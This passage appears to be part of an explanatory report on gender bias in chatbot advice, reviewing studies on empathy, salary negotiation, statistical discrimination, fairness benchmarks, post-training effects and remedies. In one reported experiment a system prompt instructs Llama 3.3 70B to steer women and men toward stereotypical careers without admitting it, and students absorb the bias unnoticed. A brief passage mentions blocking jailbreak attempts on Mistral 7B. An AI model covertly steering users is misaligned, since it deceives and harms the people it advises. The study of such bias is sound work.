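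*Harsher on Male?*, which used matched prompts and newer models, gives better evidence that gender alone can change the amount of empathy. When users asked about having wronged a partner, empathy took up a larger share of the answers to women. But a model may respond differently to someone who is depressed.

*Large Language Models Amplify Empathic Gender Stereotypes* (Dai, Ma and Wu, 2025) examines gender stereotypes about empathy in models' answers, not how warmly models treat users. The study asked 626 people, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, two DeepSeek models and ERNIE-Bot whether the main character in each of 12 short descriptions was more likely to be a man or a woman. In one description, the character feels sad on seeing other people cry.

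The models chose "woman" far more often than people did. For descriptions of comforting or helping others, the gap was about 43 percentage points in English and 27 in Chinese. The forced choice may have exaggerated the gap, because a model that only slightly favors "woman" might give that answer nearly every time, whereas people with an equally slight preference would probably be more divided.

When Dai and colleagues then asked for recommendations, the models tended to suggest university subjects and careers that require a lot of empathy to women, and ones that require little to men. This may explain results like Plan International's, in which girls heard about nursing and childcare. Being seen as empathetic doesn't help a woman who wants to study engineering. The models' association of women with empathy also doesn't mean that they would respond more kindly to a woman who was upset.

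### Comfort and concrete steps

If chatbots do give women more comfort and men more instructions, it isn't obvious which group is better off. Someone whose mother has just died may not want a plan, while someone whose colleague is harassing her may need one urgently.

LLYC considers the pattern harmful to both women and men. In its scenarios, the models often told women that their anger was legitimate but rarely suggested ways to act on it. In 12% of the men's scenarios, the models recommended legal self-protection, such as documenting everything in writing. A woman in a custody dispute might need that advice just as much. Men got less acknowledgement of their feelings, which LLYC says could teach them to suppress emotions. Because the scenarios were not matched, these examples are more useful as illustrations of the problem than as measurements of it.

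LLYC objects that a third of the answers in its women's scenarios blamed the structure of society and avoided practical solutions. Zhang and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint. The women in their study got plenty of concrete steps, from spreadsheets to mindfulness exercises, but no recognition that the difficulty might lie outside them. An answer that corrected one fault by moving towards the other would still be open to criticism.

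The two complaints are compatible, because an answer can describe a situation as unfair and still include steps for dealing with it. DeepSeek did this for the 74 goals that came with both an obstacle and a way around it. An audit should score sympathy, explanation and practical help separately. It should also count the steps, because a long, sympathetic answer may contain as many as a short, blunt one, even though they take up a smaller share of the text.

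A woman might tell a chatbot that she feels useless because her manager keeps giving her projects to a junior colleague. If the chatbot says only that her feelings are valid, she may feel understood but be no closer to getting the projects back. If it suggests ten minutes of mindfulness a day, it gives her something to do but treats her distress as the whole problem. A more useful answer would acknowledge that the situation sounds discouraging, suggest that she write down which projects were moved and when, and help her prepare to ask her manager why. A man who describes the same situation should get the same answer, including the sympathy.

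## Telling a stereotype from advice that fits the person

A woman and a man who describe the same problem at work should usually get the same advice, but some questions have different right answers for women and men. For example, a woman who asks about a new medicine may need to know whether it is safe in pregnancy. A difference between two answers therefore shows stereotyping only if gender was not a good reason for the difference.

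### The argument from averages

The case for letting gender affect advice has four steps:

1. A request for advice usually leaves out facts that matter, such as whether the user wants children.
2. Women and men differ on average in some of these facts, so gender carries information about them.
3. A model that uses this information will guess the missing facts correctly more often.
4. Better guesses lead to advice that serves users better.

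Eloundou and colleagues briefly mention this argument for personalising answers to maximise the expected benefit to users, but they counter that a name does not reliably indicate a user's gender or race.

The argument doesn't depend on hostility towards women. Economists distinguish statistical discrimination, which rests on beliefs about a group's average, from taste-based discrimination, which rests on dislike of the group. *Experiments on Labor Market Discrimination* (Kingsuwankul, Rott and Reuben, 2026) describes a hiring experiment that separates the two. Managers chose between a pool of women born in even-numbered months and a pool of men born in odd-numbered months. Some saw labels that gave the pools' gender, and others saw only the birth months. The managers favoured the men's pool in much the same way under both labels, so they seemed to be picking the workers they expected to perform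 better rather than avoiding women.

A chatbot can often get the missing facts easily. Unlike an employer reading a pile of CVs, who can't question every applicant, it can ask whether the user would rather have more money or more time at home. If the user wants an immediate answer, it can cover both possibilities in two sentences. Knowing an average may discourage asking. In another experiment in the same review, evaluators could pay for information about individual candidates in maths and science. They bought too little, which increased the advantage of candidates from the pool with the better record.

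Gender carries some information about what a person prefers, but often not much. Jalal (2026), in *Screening Women Out?*, found that women looking for work in Pakistan were 7 percentage points more likely than men to prefer remote jobs. Suppose 54% of women and 47% of men prefer remote work to higher pay, and a chatbot has to put one of the two first. With equal numbers of women and men, putting remote work first for everyone would suit 50.5% of users. Putting remote work first for women and higher pay first for men would suit 53.5%, or 3 percentage points more. With a 7-point gap, knowing the user's gender can never improve the guess by more than 3.5 points. If the figures were 60% and 53%, it wouldn't improve the guess at all, because remote work would be the better guess for both.

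The average implied by a model's advice may also be wrong. Kingsuwankul and colleagues note that stereotypes can contain some truth and still exaggerate the differences between groups. In a field experiment they describe, employers underestimated female programmers who were as skilled as the men. The odds ratio that Born and colleagues found for remote work corresponds to a gap of about 20 points between women and men, far more than the 7 points in Jalal's study. The two figures come from different countries and measure different things, so they don't prove that the models exaggerate. But defending the models by appealing to averages requires evidence that women's and men's preferences really are that far apart.

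Using women's average preferences to guess what a particular woman wants can make advice worse, even if the guesses are right more often. The mistakes always fall on women who differ from the average, whereas random mistakes would be spread across everyone. Women who care most about money, for example, may get the same wrong advice from every chatbot they try.

### The argument against accurate averages

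Born and colleagues argue that applying a group's average preferences to someone who has revealed nothing about her own is statistical discrimination, even if the average is accurate. This is their reply to the defence that the models merely predict what women and men tend to want. They add that preferences depend on workplace norms, on who expects to look after the children, and on how different arrangements affect a career. A model that learns past preferences may therefore help to preserve the conditions that produced them.

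Calling the advice statistical discrimination doesn't show that it is wrong, because someone could accept the label and argue that advice based on averages helps most users. The objection to such advice is stronger when the chatbot could have asked the user about her situation, because she then bears the risk of a wrong guess just to avoid one question.

The claim about conditions requires a feedback loop, in which advice based on a stereotype makes the stereotype come true. Kingsuwankul and colleagues produced such a loop in a laboratory labour market. Workers chose which of two tasks to specialise in, and employers could see their choice and their gender but not their ability. Without stereotypes, workers specialised in what they were good at. When the experimenters introduced arbitrary gender stereotypes, women and men moved into different tasks and employers hired accordingly. This continued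 even after everyone knew that women and men were equally able. Whether chatbots sustain a similar loop is unknown, because real labour markets are far more complicated and Born and colleagues did not measure what users do with a chatbot's advice.

Although this argument is a good reason not to guess a user's wishes from her gender, it does little to justify disregarding wishes she has stated. A preference that grew out of unfair conditions is still her own. If Carolina says she wants shorter hours because she will be doing most of the childcare, a chatbot that steered her towards stock options would be overriding her.

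### What women choose when they can see the pay

Born and colleagues cite Jalal's study as evidence that women's and men's preferences for family-friendly terms become more similar when they can see how much pay those terms cost them. Jalal worked with Pakistan's largest online job platform, where about 55% of advertisements didn't state a salary. Large firms tended to pay more, but they were also more likely to hide the salary and less likely to offer flexible hours or remote work. A woman reading the advertisements could see that a large firm was inflexible without seeing what it paid.

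In an experiment with 20,088 jobs at 8,906 firms, Jalal randomly required some advertisements to state the salary and left it optional for others. Stating it raised women's applications to large firms by 95% and men's by 59%, although pay and conditions there had not changed. Among jobs with no stated salary, remote ones attracted 167% more applications from women and 67% more from men than other jobs did. When salaries were visible, the figure for women fell by 82 percentage points, while the figure for men stayed about the same.

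Firms had chosen which jobs to advertise as remote, so those jobs may have differed in other ways. Jalal therefore ran a separate exercise in which job seekers chose between invented jobs with randomly assigned features. When pay was hidden, women were 13 percentage points less likely to choose an on-site job at a large firm than a similar remote job. When pay was shown, remote work no longer made a difference. The salaries shown were 10% to 20% above what each person expected, so the exercise shows only that women would give up remote work for a higher salary than they expected.

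Born and colleagues describe the finding as one about long-term pay, but Jalal disclosed only the salary for the job on offer. The experiment also doesn't show that conditions had shaped what women wanted. They may have liked remote work as much as before and only learned how much pay they would give up for it. The finding still weakens the argument from averages, because past choices can be a poor guide to what women would choose with better information. A model that learned from those choices would recommend remote work to women too readily. A better answer would tell both women and men the difference in pay, for example that the office job pays $8,000 more.

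### When ignoring gender is the mistake

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that training a model to ignore gender to avoid these problems causes a different kind of failure. For example, the US military draft applies only to men, so a model that treats men and women alike will give a wrong answer about it. They call the ability to recognise such differences "difference awareness". Of the 37 existing fairness tests for language models they reviewed, 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault.

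Their own test has eight parts with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. In half of the questions, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. In one question, a clothing shop bans headwear, and the model must choose which item the shop could refuse to let a job applicant wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. Treating the two alike would be wrong, because US law requires employers to make reasonable allowance for religious practice.

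Each model gets two scores:

DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E)

On questions where the groups differ, A counts the answers that pick the right group, B those that pick the wrong one, and C those that say there is no difference. On questions where the groups should be treated the same, D and E count the answers that pick one group or the other.

Suppose a model picks the right group 600 times, the wrong group 100 times and neither group 300 times. Its DiffAware score is 600/1,000, or 0.6. If it also picks a group on 200 questions where it shouldn't, its CtxtAware score is 600/800, or 0.75. Both scores are necessary because a model that always picked a group, and picked the right one wherever one existed, would get a perfect 1 for DiffAware but only 0.5 for CtxtAware.

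In late 2024, Wang and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 families, all of which have since been replaced. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the study's new test. More capable models had higher CtxtAware scores but not higher DiffAware scores.

Wang and colleagues tried four instructions to be unbiased on three of the larger models, and these usually lowered the models' DiffAware scores. In some cases, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation now said that neither women nor men were. Instructions to pay more attention to differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware, and no single instruction made the models better at telling when a difference mattered.

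Half of the test's eight parts concern values, such as whether to make a greater effort to recruit Black Americans into an occupation, so a low score on them may reflect disagreement with the researchers rather than ignorance. The test also combines gender with race, religion and other characteristics, and contains no requests for personal advice, so it can't measure how often chatbots fail women by ignoring their gender. The results still show that an instruction to ignore gender can remove correct information along with stereotypes.

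### Asking for more when women pay a penalty for it

Negotiation is the hardest case, because the relevant average describes how other people treat women, not what women want. Hannah Riley Bowles, a co-author of the 2026 audit of negotiation advice, also led the best-known research on the penalty women face for negotiating, often called backlash. In *Social incentives for gender differences in the propensity to initiate negotiations*, Bowles, Babcock and Lai (2007) asked people to rate job candidates who did or did not ask for better pay. The table shows the average ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

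| Experiment | Man doesn't ask | Man asks | Woman doesn't ask | Woman asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 119 students rate an applicant for a bank internship | 5.94 | 5.26 | 6.19 | 4.63 |
| 236 adults rate an internal candidate for a management job | 3.24 | 3.02 | 3.94 | 2.80 |

In the second experiment, asking made no significant difference to the man's rating but lowered the woman's by more than a point. Part of the reason is that the woman who didn't ask got the highest rating of all. The woman and the man who asked were rated only 0.22 points apart, which suggests that much of what she lost was a bonus for not asking. A simple request lowered her rating as much as an assertive one, which casts doubt on the common advice to ask gently.

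The people who gave these ratings had nothing at stake, and the candidates were imaginary. *Negotiation, Employer Demand, and Gender Disparities* (Chotiputsilp, Kim and Van Effenterre, 2026) came closer to real hiring. The researchers paid 493 recruiters in the United States and Canada to evaluate candidates for software jobs. Each candidate had received an informal offer of $130,000 and asked for more. The researchers varied the candidate's gender and the size of the request.

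Women and men gained about the same amount of money by asking for more. Recruiters offered around $14,600 more to candidates whose requests were above the employer's target than to those whose requests were below it. But high requests increased the risk of rejection more for women, by roughly 3 percentage points, and helped them less in getting a senior position. Recruiters took a high request as a sign of skill in men but not in women.

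From these results, Chotiputsilp and colleagues estimate that the best request is about 12% above the initial offer for a woman and 21% to 30% above it for a man. That is about $146,000 for Carolina and at least $157,000 for Rodrigo. A chatbot that gave them those figures would be advising equally qualified people to ask for different amounts, yet each figure might be the best request for that person.

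This is a serious argument for different advice, but it doesn't justify simply giving women a lower number. The estimate averages over recruiters who behaved very differently. The extra risk of rejection came entirely from recruiters who tended to prefer men, so a woman who followed the estimate with any other recruiter could ask for too little. The employer's policy also mattered. When recruiters believed that the advertisement hadn't stated a salary range, a high request raised a man's chance of a senior recommendation by about 11 percentage points more than a woman's, compared with about 2 points when they believed that it had.

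Candidates should also decide for themselves how much risk to take, since a small chance of rejection may matter much more to someone who is out of work than to someone with another offer. And if every chatbot told women to ask for less, high requests from women would stay unusual. While 91% of the recruiters said that requests above target were common, only 62% said so about requests from women.

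Other recent research makes backlash look less predictable. In *Can Agentic Black Women Get Ahead?*, a study of nearly 2,000 people, Black and White women lost status when they behaved dominantly, but so did men. *Relationship Building in Negotiation*, an article by the Harvard Program on Negotiation, describes five studies in which people rated women more highly than men as negotiating partners and were more eager to negotiate with them again. Losing an offer by negotiating also seems uncommon. Hiring managers in a survey reported by George Mason University (2024) had made an average of 26.9 job offers in their careers and withdrawn 1.73 of them after the candidate negotiated. That is about 6% of all offers, though the share must be higher among candidates who negotiated, and the figure isn't broken down by gender.

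In *Explaining gender differences in negotiation*, Mazei, Bear and colleagues (2026) repeated an influential study and again found that women asked for lower salaries than men because they expected people to judge them more harshly. The original study had suggested that this difference disappears when women negotiate for a friend, but the replication found no such effect. A chatbot that tells a woman to imagine she is asking for someone else would be relying on a result that was not replicated.

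A chatbot could also base its advice on averages for groups defined by something other than gender. Dolan (2026) reports in *Lower-class employees face greater professional backlash for negotiating their salaries* that people from lower social classes also face harsher penalties for negotiating. If backlash justified recommending lower salaries to women, it would also justify recommending them to anyone whose writing suggested a poor background.

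A good answer would first give Carolina and Rodrigo the same market range. It could then tell Carolina that some recruiters react worse to high requests from women, that this risk seems smaller where the employer publishes its pay range, and that asking for less would reduce it. She could then decide whether the chance of a higher salary is worth the risk.

### Leave, violence and eating disorders

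Advice about parental leave often combines recovery from birth, which only the parent who gives birth needs, with time with the baby, which either parent may want. The advice should depend on whether the user is expecting a child, so a chatbot should mention leave both to a woman who says she is pregnant and to a man who says his partner is. If a user considering a job offer hasn't mentioned children, the chatbot can suggest reading the leave policy before accepting, whether the user is a man or a woman. Telling only women to negotiate for leave could even harm them, because raising it signals to the employer that they may soon be away.

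Someone planning to leave a violent partner may be in danger, and women face partner violence more often than men. That is a good reason to take a woman's account seriously, but not to take a man's less seriously. A warning is worth including if

p > c / h

where p is the chance of serious danger, c is the cost of an unnecessary warning, and h is the harm if someone who needs the warning doesn't get it. Suppose that missing a real danger is 100 times as bad as including an unnecessary paragraph. The warning is then worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. If that chance were 10% for women and 4% for men who described similar threats, both should get the warning, even though the averages differ. Gender could still affect the details. If a local refuge accepts only women, a man needs the address of another service.

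The same reasoning applies to the eating-disorder warnings that ChatGPT gave only to girls in Plan International's test. Even if girls are at greater risk, a short warning would do a boy little harm compared with missing a disorder. What the user writes is also a better guide than gender. A boy who says he skips meals and feels guilty after eating needs the warning more than a girl who asks how to get fit for football. A chatbot could reasonably omit it for her, since repeated warnings might lead girls to think that any interest in exercise is a symptom.

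In each of these cases, the averages may be accurate, but the advice should depend mainly on the user's situation and on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### Checking a single answer

The simplest check is to compare a model's advice on a prompt pair, in which a woman and a man state the same facts. Some differences are justified, such as a warning to the woman about backlash, so each one needs a closer look before it counts as stereotyping.

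Another check is to state the user's preferences. If Carolina adds that she cares most about pay and doesn't need flexible hours, but the model still recommends flexible hours, it is giving more weight to a belief about women than to what she said.

It also helps to check whether the answer explains how it used gender. If a chatbot tells Carolina that "some recruiters react badly when women ask for more", she can question or ignore that claim, which she can't do if it only suggests a lower figure. Chatbots may not volunteer such explanations. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, found that several popular chatbots made racially stereotypical recommendations, whether users had stated their race or only hinted at it, and that the answers obscured the influence of race. The study did not test gender, but the same lack of explanation would make gendered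 advice hard to recognise. An explanation can help the user judge the advice, but it doesn't prove what caused the advice, because it can be false.

The last check is whether the answer helps the user pursue their goal or replaces it with another. When Carolina asks how to get a higher salary, telling her about the risk of backlash helps her pursue that goal, but telling her that a good relationship with her manager matters more than money replaces it. An answer can fail this check even when a man gets exactly the same one, though in that case the problem may not be a stereotype about women.

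### Crossing gender with stated facts

Researchers can combine the first two checks by varying both the user's gender and what the user says. Suppose they ask a model for advice on a job offer and count how often its advice mentions childcare. The figures in this table are invented.

| What the user states | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about children | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| "I don't want children" | 5% | 4% | 1 point |
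| "I'm the main carer for my children" | 85% | 60% | 25 points |

When users don't mention children, only the gender cue can explain the 30-point gap. This row alone can't show whether the model is guessing and would drop the guess if corrected, or whether it treats childcare as a women's subject whatever the user says.

The gap almost disappears for users who say they don't want children, so the assumption has little effect on the advice once a woman contradicts it. This pattern is consistent with statistical discrimination, where the model uses gender in place of missing information. That doesn't excuse the gap in the first row, because most women who ask a chatbot about a salary won't think to mention that they don't want children.

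Missing information can't explain the gap among main carers, because these women and men have stated the same responsibility. A father who looks after his children needs childcare as much as a mother does. The model may give too little weight to his statement that he is the main carer, or it may associate childcare with mothers even when the father provides the care. Either way, the men lose out, because 40% of them get advice that doesn't mention childcare. The remedy would be to raise childcare with more of these fathers while still raising it just as often with the mothers.

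The table also makes it possible to estimate what the model assumes about users who say nothing. If it treated each of them as either a main carer or someone who doesn't want children, the share it treated as main carers would be:

q = (r − n) / (c − n)

Here r is the rate when the user states nothing, n is the rate for users who don't want children, and c is the rate for main carers. For women, q is (40 − 5) / (85 − 5), or about 44%. For men, it is (10 − 4) / (60 − 4), or about 11%. Researchers could compare these figures with survey data on people in the same occupation. If only 25% of the women were main carers, the model's advice would exaggerate a real difference. The calculation is rough because many people, such as those who share childcare equally or hope to have children later, fit neither description.

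With 100 answers for each combination of gender and statement, the gaps of 30 and 25 points would both be too large to be due to chance. The 5-point difference between them could be due to chance, as could the 1-point gap among users who don't want children. Researchers would need many more answers to find out whether stating a fact had slightly reduced a gap.

A third column, for users who give no sign of their gender, would show which group the model treats differently from its default. If the model raised childcare with 12% of the users in this column who said nothing about children, it would mainly be adding the subject for women, whereas a figure of 38% would mean it was mainly leaving the subject out for men.

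The custody study by Harašta and colleagues has a similar structure, with nine possible facts about each parent. With one of the four models, Eve got more time with the children than Adam when the parent had clinical depression or was moving away. Adam got more when the parent had abused alcohol, handled money irresponsibly or abused a child. Averaging over the nine facts would have hidden these reversals. But the model was dividing custody rather than advising a parent, and the facts covered the parents' conduct and circumstances, not what a user wanted.

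Studies of advice to women could also use a method from research on other groups. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), a study of AI advice to autistic users, used dilemmas with no single right answer and varied a stated trait, such as whether the user was introverted or extroverted. The researchers weren't sure beforehand whether models would tell introverts to stay at home or encourage them to go out. The models were more likely to tell introverts to skip a social event.

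A study of gender could measure the effect of a stated preference in the same way, then compare it with the effect of gender. Suppose that saying "I'd like flexible hours" makes a model 30 percentage points more likely to recommend them, and that saying only "I'm a woman" makes it 20 points more likely. Mentioning her gender would then have two thirds as much effect as an explicit request.

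## Causes, remedies and effects on the women advised

Varying a user's gender and stated wishes shows how much each affects a model's advice, but not why. The reason matters for improving the advice because a developer can change a chatbot's instructions in an afternoon, but changing the text it learned from means training a new model.

### Where gendered advice could come from

Born and colleagues name several possible sources of the gaps they found, including the text a model first learns from and post-training. If articles for women discuss flexible hours more often than articles for men do, a model can learn the link without anyone intending it. Post-training often relies on people's approval, and someone rating a reply to Carolina, for example, may reward a thoughtful mention of childcare.

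The system prompt could also contribute to stereotyping, for example by telling the model to tailor its advice to the user. A stored profile could then supply her name.

The way a model chooses among possible answers can change the size of the gender gap in its advice. Suppose it gives flexible hours a 55% chance of coming first on a woman's list and a 45% chance on a man's. If it chooses at random in those proportions, the gap is 10 percentage points, but if it always takes the likelier option, the gap grows to 100 points because every woman gets flexible hours first and no man does.

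An audit records only the combined result. Two models could both recommend $2,000 less to women, one because it learned the gap from its training text and the other because post-training introduced it. Their answers would look the same. Separating the sources takes different experiments:

| Possible source | Experiment | What researchers need |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Train two copies of a model, one on text with a weaker link between women and childcare, and compare their advice | Control over the training |
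| Post-training | Send the same requests to versions of the model from before and after each stage | The earlier versions |
| System prompt | Change only the instructions | The instructions the service really uses |
| Stored profile | Ask with and without the profile | The exact text the service inserts |
| Choice among answers | Repeat the requests with more and less randomness | Access to that setting |

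Outside researchers can write their own system prompts and profiles, and some services let them adjust how random the model's responses are. But they can't retrain a closed model such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 or get the version that existed before post-training.

### Before and after post-training

In 2024, Eloundou and colleagues compared OpenAI's models with earlier versions and found that bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning, the reward stage of post-training. But those models are now outdated, and the researchers counted harmful stereotypes, so their results can't show whether reinforcement learning reduced gaps in recommended pay.

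OpenAI still evaluates first-person fairness, and its system card for GPT-5.6 (2026), the safety report that accompanies the model, has a section on it. If the test resembles the 2024 test, it will have the same limitation.

A newer comparison is less reassuring about post-training. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, whose developer publishes its training data and a copy from each training stage. They had the model write stories about people in 15 occupations before post-training and after each of three post-training stages. In those stages, the model learned first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally from tasks whose answers a program can check.

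When the prompt left out the person's gender, the odds that the model wrote about a woman rose at every stage, to 2.31, 2.77 and then 3.14 times the original odds, but the stereotypes about occupations remained. For example, if the original model wrote 80% of nurses and 20% of engineers as women, multiplying the odds by 3.14 would raise those shares to about 93% and 44%. Nurses would still be women far more often than engineers.

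The example answers don't seem to explain the rise. Gadhia and colleagues searched about 2.1 million of them and found only 7.7% more female words than male ones. For most of the 15 occupations, the examples referred more often to men than to women.

A difference in prompts may explain part of the first increase. The original model continued a story from its opening, while the later versions followed an instruction to write one. This difference can't explain the further rise from 2.31 to 3.14, because the later versions all got the same instruction.

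When the prompt stated the person's gender, post-training made the content of stories about men more varied, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. Stories about women became 0.27 standard deviations more varied after the first stage, but were not significantly more varied than the original model's after either of the other two stages. If the same happened in advice, women would get more uniform suggestions than men, but the study didn't test advice.

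*Harsher on Male?* also compared how models replied, before and after post-training, to users who had behaved badly. Post-training often made the replies to men more punitive while keeping the therapeutic tone towards women. This difference also remained in larger models.

These findings are compatible with OpenAI's, because post-training can reduce one kind of bias and increase another. People who rate answers will probably mark down an insulting remark about women. They have less reason to mark down a gentle reply to a woman, since it looks wrong only when compared with the harsher reply to a man.

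### Telling a model to ignore gender

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model not to stereotype. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B write career plans for invented students whose biographies were identical except for names and pronouns. A neutral system prompt instructed the model to rely only on each student's experience and skills, not on gender stereotypes. A biased one instructed it to steer women and men towards stereotypical occupations without admitting it.

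A classifier then counted "agentic" sentences, which describe independent, goal-directed or successful behaviour. With the neutral prompt, these sentences made up 61% of the men's plans and 59% of the women's, a difference that could be due to chance. With the biased prompt, the figures were 63% and 29%. The same model wrote the plans under both prompts, so changing the system prompt alone can produce a gap this large.

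With the neutral prompt, women and men were treated equally mainly because both were recommended jobs associated with men. Of the plans for women, 67.5% recommended an occupation in which men hold more than 60% of US jobs, and the share was the same for men. The published rates imply that only about 3% of the women's plans recommended an occupation in which women hold more than 60% of jobs.

A comparison between women and men would give these plans a perfect score. But their strong tilt towards men's jobs looks more like a default than a judgement about each student, because the researchers had balanced the four biographies between achievement and caring for others. The plans may still have been good ones if the biographies happened to suit jobs that men usually hold.

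The study didn't test the model without instructions about gender, so it can't show how much bias the neutral prompt removed. It also didn't measure whether the plans suited the students. In tests by Wang and colleagues, instructions to be unbiased usually made models worse at recognising differences that matter. A chatbot told to ignore gender might therefore no longer recommend flexible hours to every woman, but it might also stop warning women about backlash.

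### Asking a model to correct itself

A developer can instead have the model revise its answer. Rinki and colleagues tried this on the stories, hobbies and to-do lists that mT0-xxl, the 2022 model, had written in South Asian languages. They asked the model to remove bias, using either a simple prompt or a more complex one that listed the kinds of bias to look for, such as bias about gender and marital status.

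In Dravidian languages such as Tamil, the bias score of the to-do lists fell from 0.125 to 0.109 with the simple prompt and to 0.100 with the complex one, a 20% reduction. In Indo-Aryan languages such as Hindi, even the complex prompt lowered the score only from 0.177 to 0.174, a difference that could be due to chance.

These scores count words from a list, so they track wording more closely than assumptions. If a revised list replaced "chores" with an unlisted phrase, the score would fall even though the list still gave the woman the housework. The scores also average the lists for women and men, so they can fall without the gap between the two shrinking. Rinki and colleagues didn't check whether the revised lists were still useful. A current chatbot might also revise its answers much better than mT0-xxl did.

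### Finding the word that changes the answer

Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025), in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, introduced a method called ConceptX, which estimates how much each meaningful word in a prompt affects the answer. It sends the model many versions of the prompt, each with some of the words removed or replaced, and compares the answers with a target text, such as the original answer. The importance of a word is then:

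importance = average similarity with the word − average similarity without it

Suppose the answers have an average similarity of 0.80 to the original when the prompt contains "woman" and 0.55 when a neutral word replaces it. The importance of "woman" is the difference, 0.25. If the importance of "hobby" in the same prompt is 0.10, the user's question about hobbies affected the answer less than the gender cue did.

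The researchers tested this on 240 prompts that ended with "You are a woman" or "You are a man". ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in more than half of cases, while an older method did so in fewer than 10%. The gender word had less influence on GPT-4o mini than on Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B. However, "You are a woman" literally assigns a gender to the model, not the user, so the result may not apply to advice.

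Once ConceptX has found an influential word, a program can delete it before the model answers. Amara and colleagues tested this on attempts to get harmful answers from Mistral 7B. Deleting the top word cut the success rate from 46% to 24%, about as well as a prompt reminding the model to behave responsibly (22%). ConceptX has been shown to find gender cues, but they did not test whether deleting those cues reduces gender bias.

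If a chatbot service deleted "woman" from requests, the model's assumptions about women would remain, and a name or a mention of a husband could still trigger them. The deletion would also make answers worse where gender matters.

### What a biased assistant does to people's writing

Hossain and colleagues also tested whether a model's bias passes to its users. They asked 123 university students to write a career plan for one of the invented students. Some had no AI help, while others had to consult Llama 3.3 70B, which was given either the neutral or the biased system prompt, at least three times. The participants wrote the final text themselves.

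| AI help | Agentic sentences, plans for men | Agentic sentences, plans for women | Plans recommending a stereotypical job |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 63% | 45% |
| Neutral model | 68% | 64% | 39% |
| Biased model | 72% | 48% | 71% |

Much of the model's bias carried over into the students' plans. The gap in agentic sentences was 34 percentage points when the biased model wrote alone and 24 points when students wrote with its help. Of the plans for women that students wrote with the biased model, 70% recommended a job held mostly by women, compared with 15% of those written with the neutral model.

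None of the students who used the biased model reported anything unusual about its suggestions, and they rated its influence on them slightly lower than users of the neutral model did. Like ordinary users, each had seen advice for only one person.

Hossain and colleagues offer only weak evidence for their suggestion that a well-configured model may reduce the stereotypes people already have. The gap between plans for men and women was smaller with the neutral model than with no AI, but mostly because the plans for men became less agentic, while those for women hardly changed. The drop in stereotypical jobs from 45% to 39% could easily be due to chance. The neutral model's tendency to recommend men's jobs also carried over into the students' work, where 60% of the plans written for women with its help recommended one.

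The experiment shows that people can adopt a model's stereotypes without noticing. It doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary chatbots, because the researchers had told the model to be biased. The students, 72% of them men, were also writing about someone else, whereas a woman planning her own career knows what she wants and has more to lose by following a bad suggestion. A student who accepted the model's suggestion may only have wanted to finish the task, so the plans don't prove that anyone's beliefs changed.

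### What users notice

In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) asked 25 people to discuss stories that ChatGPT 3.5 had written in February 2024 about a woman, a man, a non-binary person or simply "a person". Eight participants were women, eight were men, and nine were non-binary or transgender. The stories were about buying a car, going through college, applying for jobs and life in general.

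Female participants objected to female characters who were emotional, hesitant or shy. One noticed that female characters had to work towards independence, while male characters had it from the start. Male participants also noticed some stereotypes, such as a link between women and biology degrees, but had fewer concerns and called some stories about women creative or "quite perfect". Non-binary and transgender participants were the most critical. They found the non-binary characters condescendingly written, as people whose whole lives revolved around their gender.

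These reactions suggest that asking users to report bias would miss some of it, particularly when the user doesn't belong to the group concerned. People may notice even less on their own than they did in the interviews, where the interviewer asked directly about assumptions and offence. Participants also saw all the versions of the stories about job applications together, whereas ordinary users see one answer. Most readers who reacted to DeepSeek's advice on RedNote endorsed it or took no clear position.

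Men also trusted ChatGPT more than women did, both to perform well and to behave ethically. Trust tended to fall among both groups after the interview, though the researchers couldn't tell whether reflection caused this or participants were giving the answers they thought the interviewer wanted. The study included only eight women and eight men, so the difference between men and women may not hold more widely. Participants also judged stories rather than advice they had asked for.

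Several participants wanted chatbots to ask clarifying questions before answering. This would address the assumption as well as the wording, but Gaba and colleagues didn't test whether it would reduce stereotyping.

### From a lower figure to lower pay

The salary audits did not measure what women did with the advice. Born and colleagues leave this to future research, but cite decades of evidence that people's expectations before a negotiation influence how they bargain. A chatbot's recommendation could set such an expectation, and could also act as an anchor, a number that pulls later judgements towards it.

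Women who see lower salary recommendations will probably tend to ask for less. How much less they earn depends on how many follow the advice and how much of the requested pay employers grant. Suppose a chatbot recommends $5,000 less to women, half of them follow the recommendation, and employers grant 40% of any extra amount requested. The average loss per woman advised would be $1,000 (5,000 × 0.5 × 0.4).

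Even a small difference in starting pay could add up because, as Born and colleagues note, percentage raises compound it. With raises of 3% a year, a $1,000 difference would cost a woman about $48,000 over 30 years if no later negotiation or job change closed the gap.

The effect of biased advice also depends on what people would have asked for without a chatbot. Suppose Carolina would have asked for $70,000 and Rodrigo for $75,000, and the chatbot tells her to ask for $78,000 and him to ask for $80,000. The advice is biased, but if they both follow it, they both ask for more and the gap between them shrinks from $5,000 to $2,000. This is plausible, since women tend to ask for less in some studies, including the one by Mazei and colleagues. Carolina would still have been better off with the advice Rodrigo got. Born and colleagues suggest that developers could use personalisation to counteract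 stereotypes, and they want tests of any such change to cover negotiating priorities as well as salaries.

An experiment could measure these effects by randomly assigning women to get the answer a chatbot writes for a woman, the answer it writes for a man in the same position, or no advice. The researchers would then record which terms each woman raised, how much she asked for and what she got. A mock negotiation with small cash prizes would be a sensible start, because no woman would risk her own salary.
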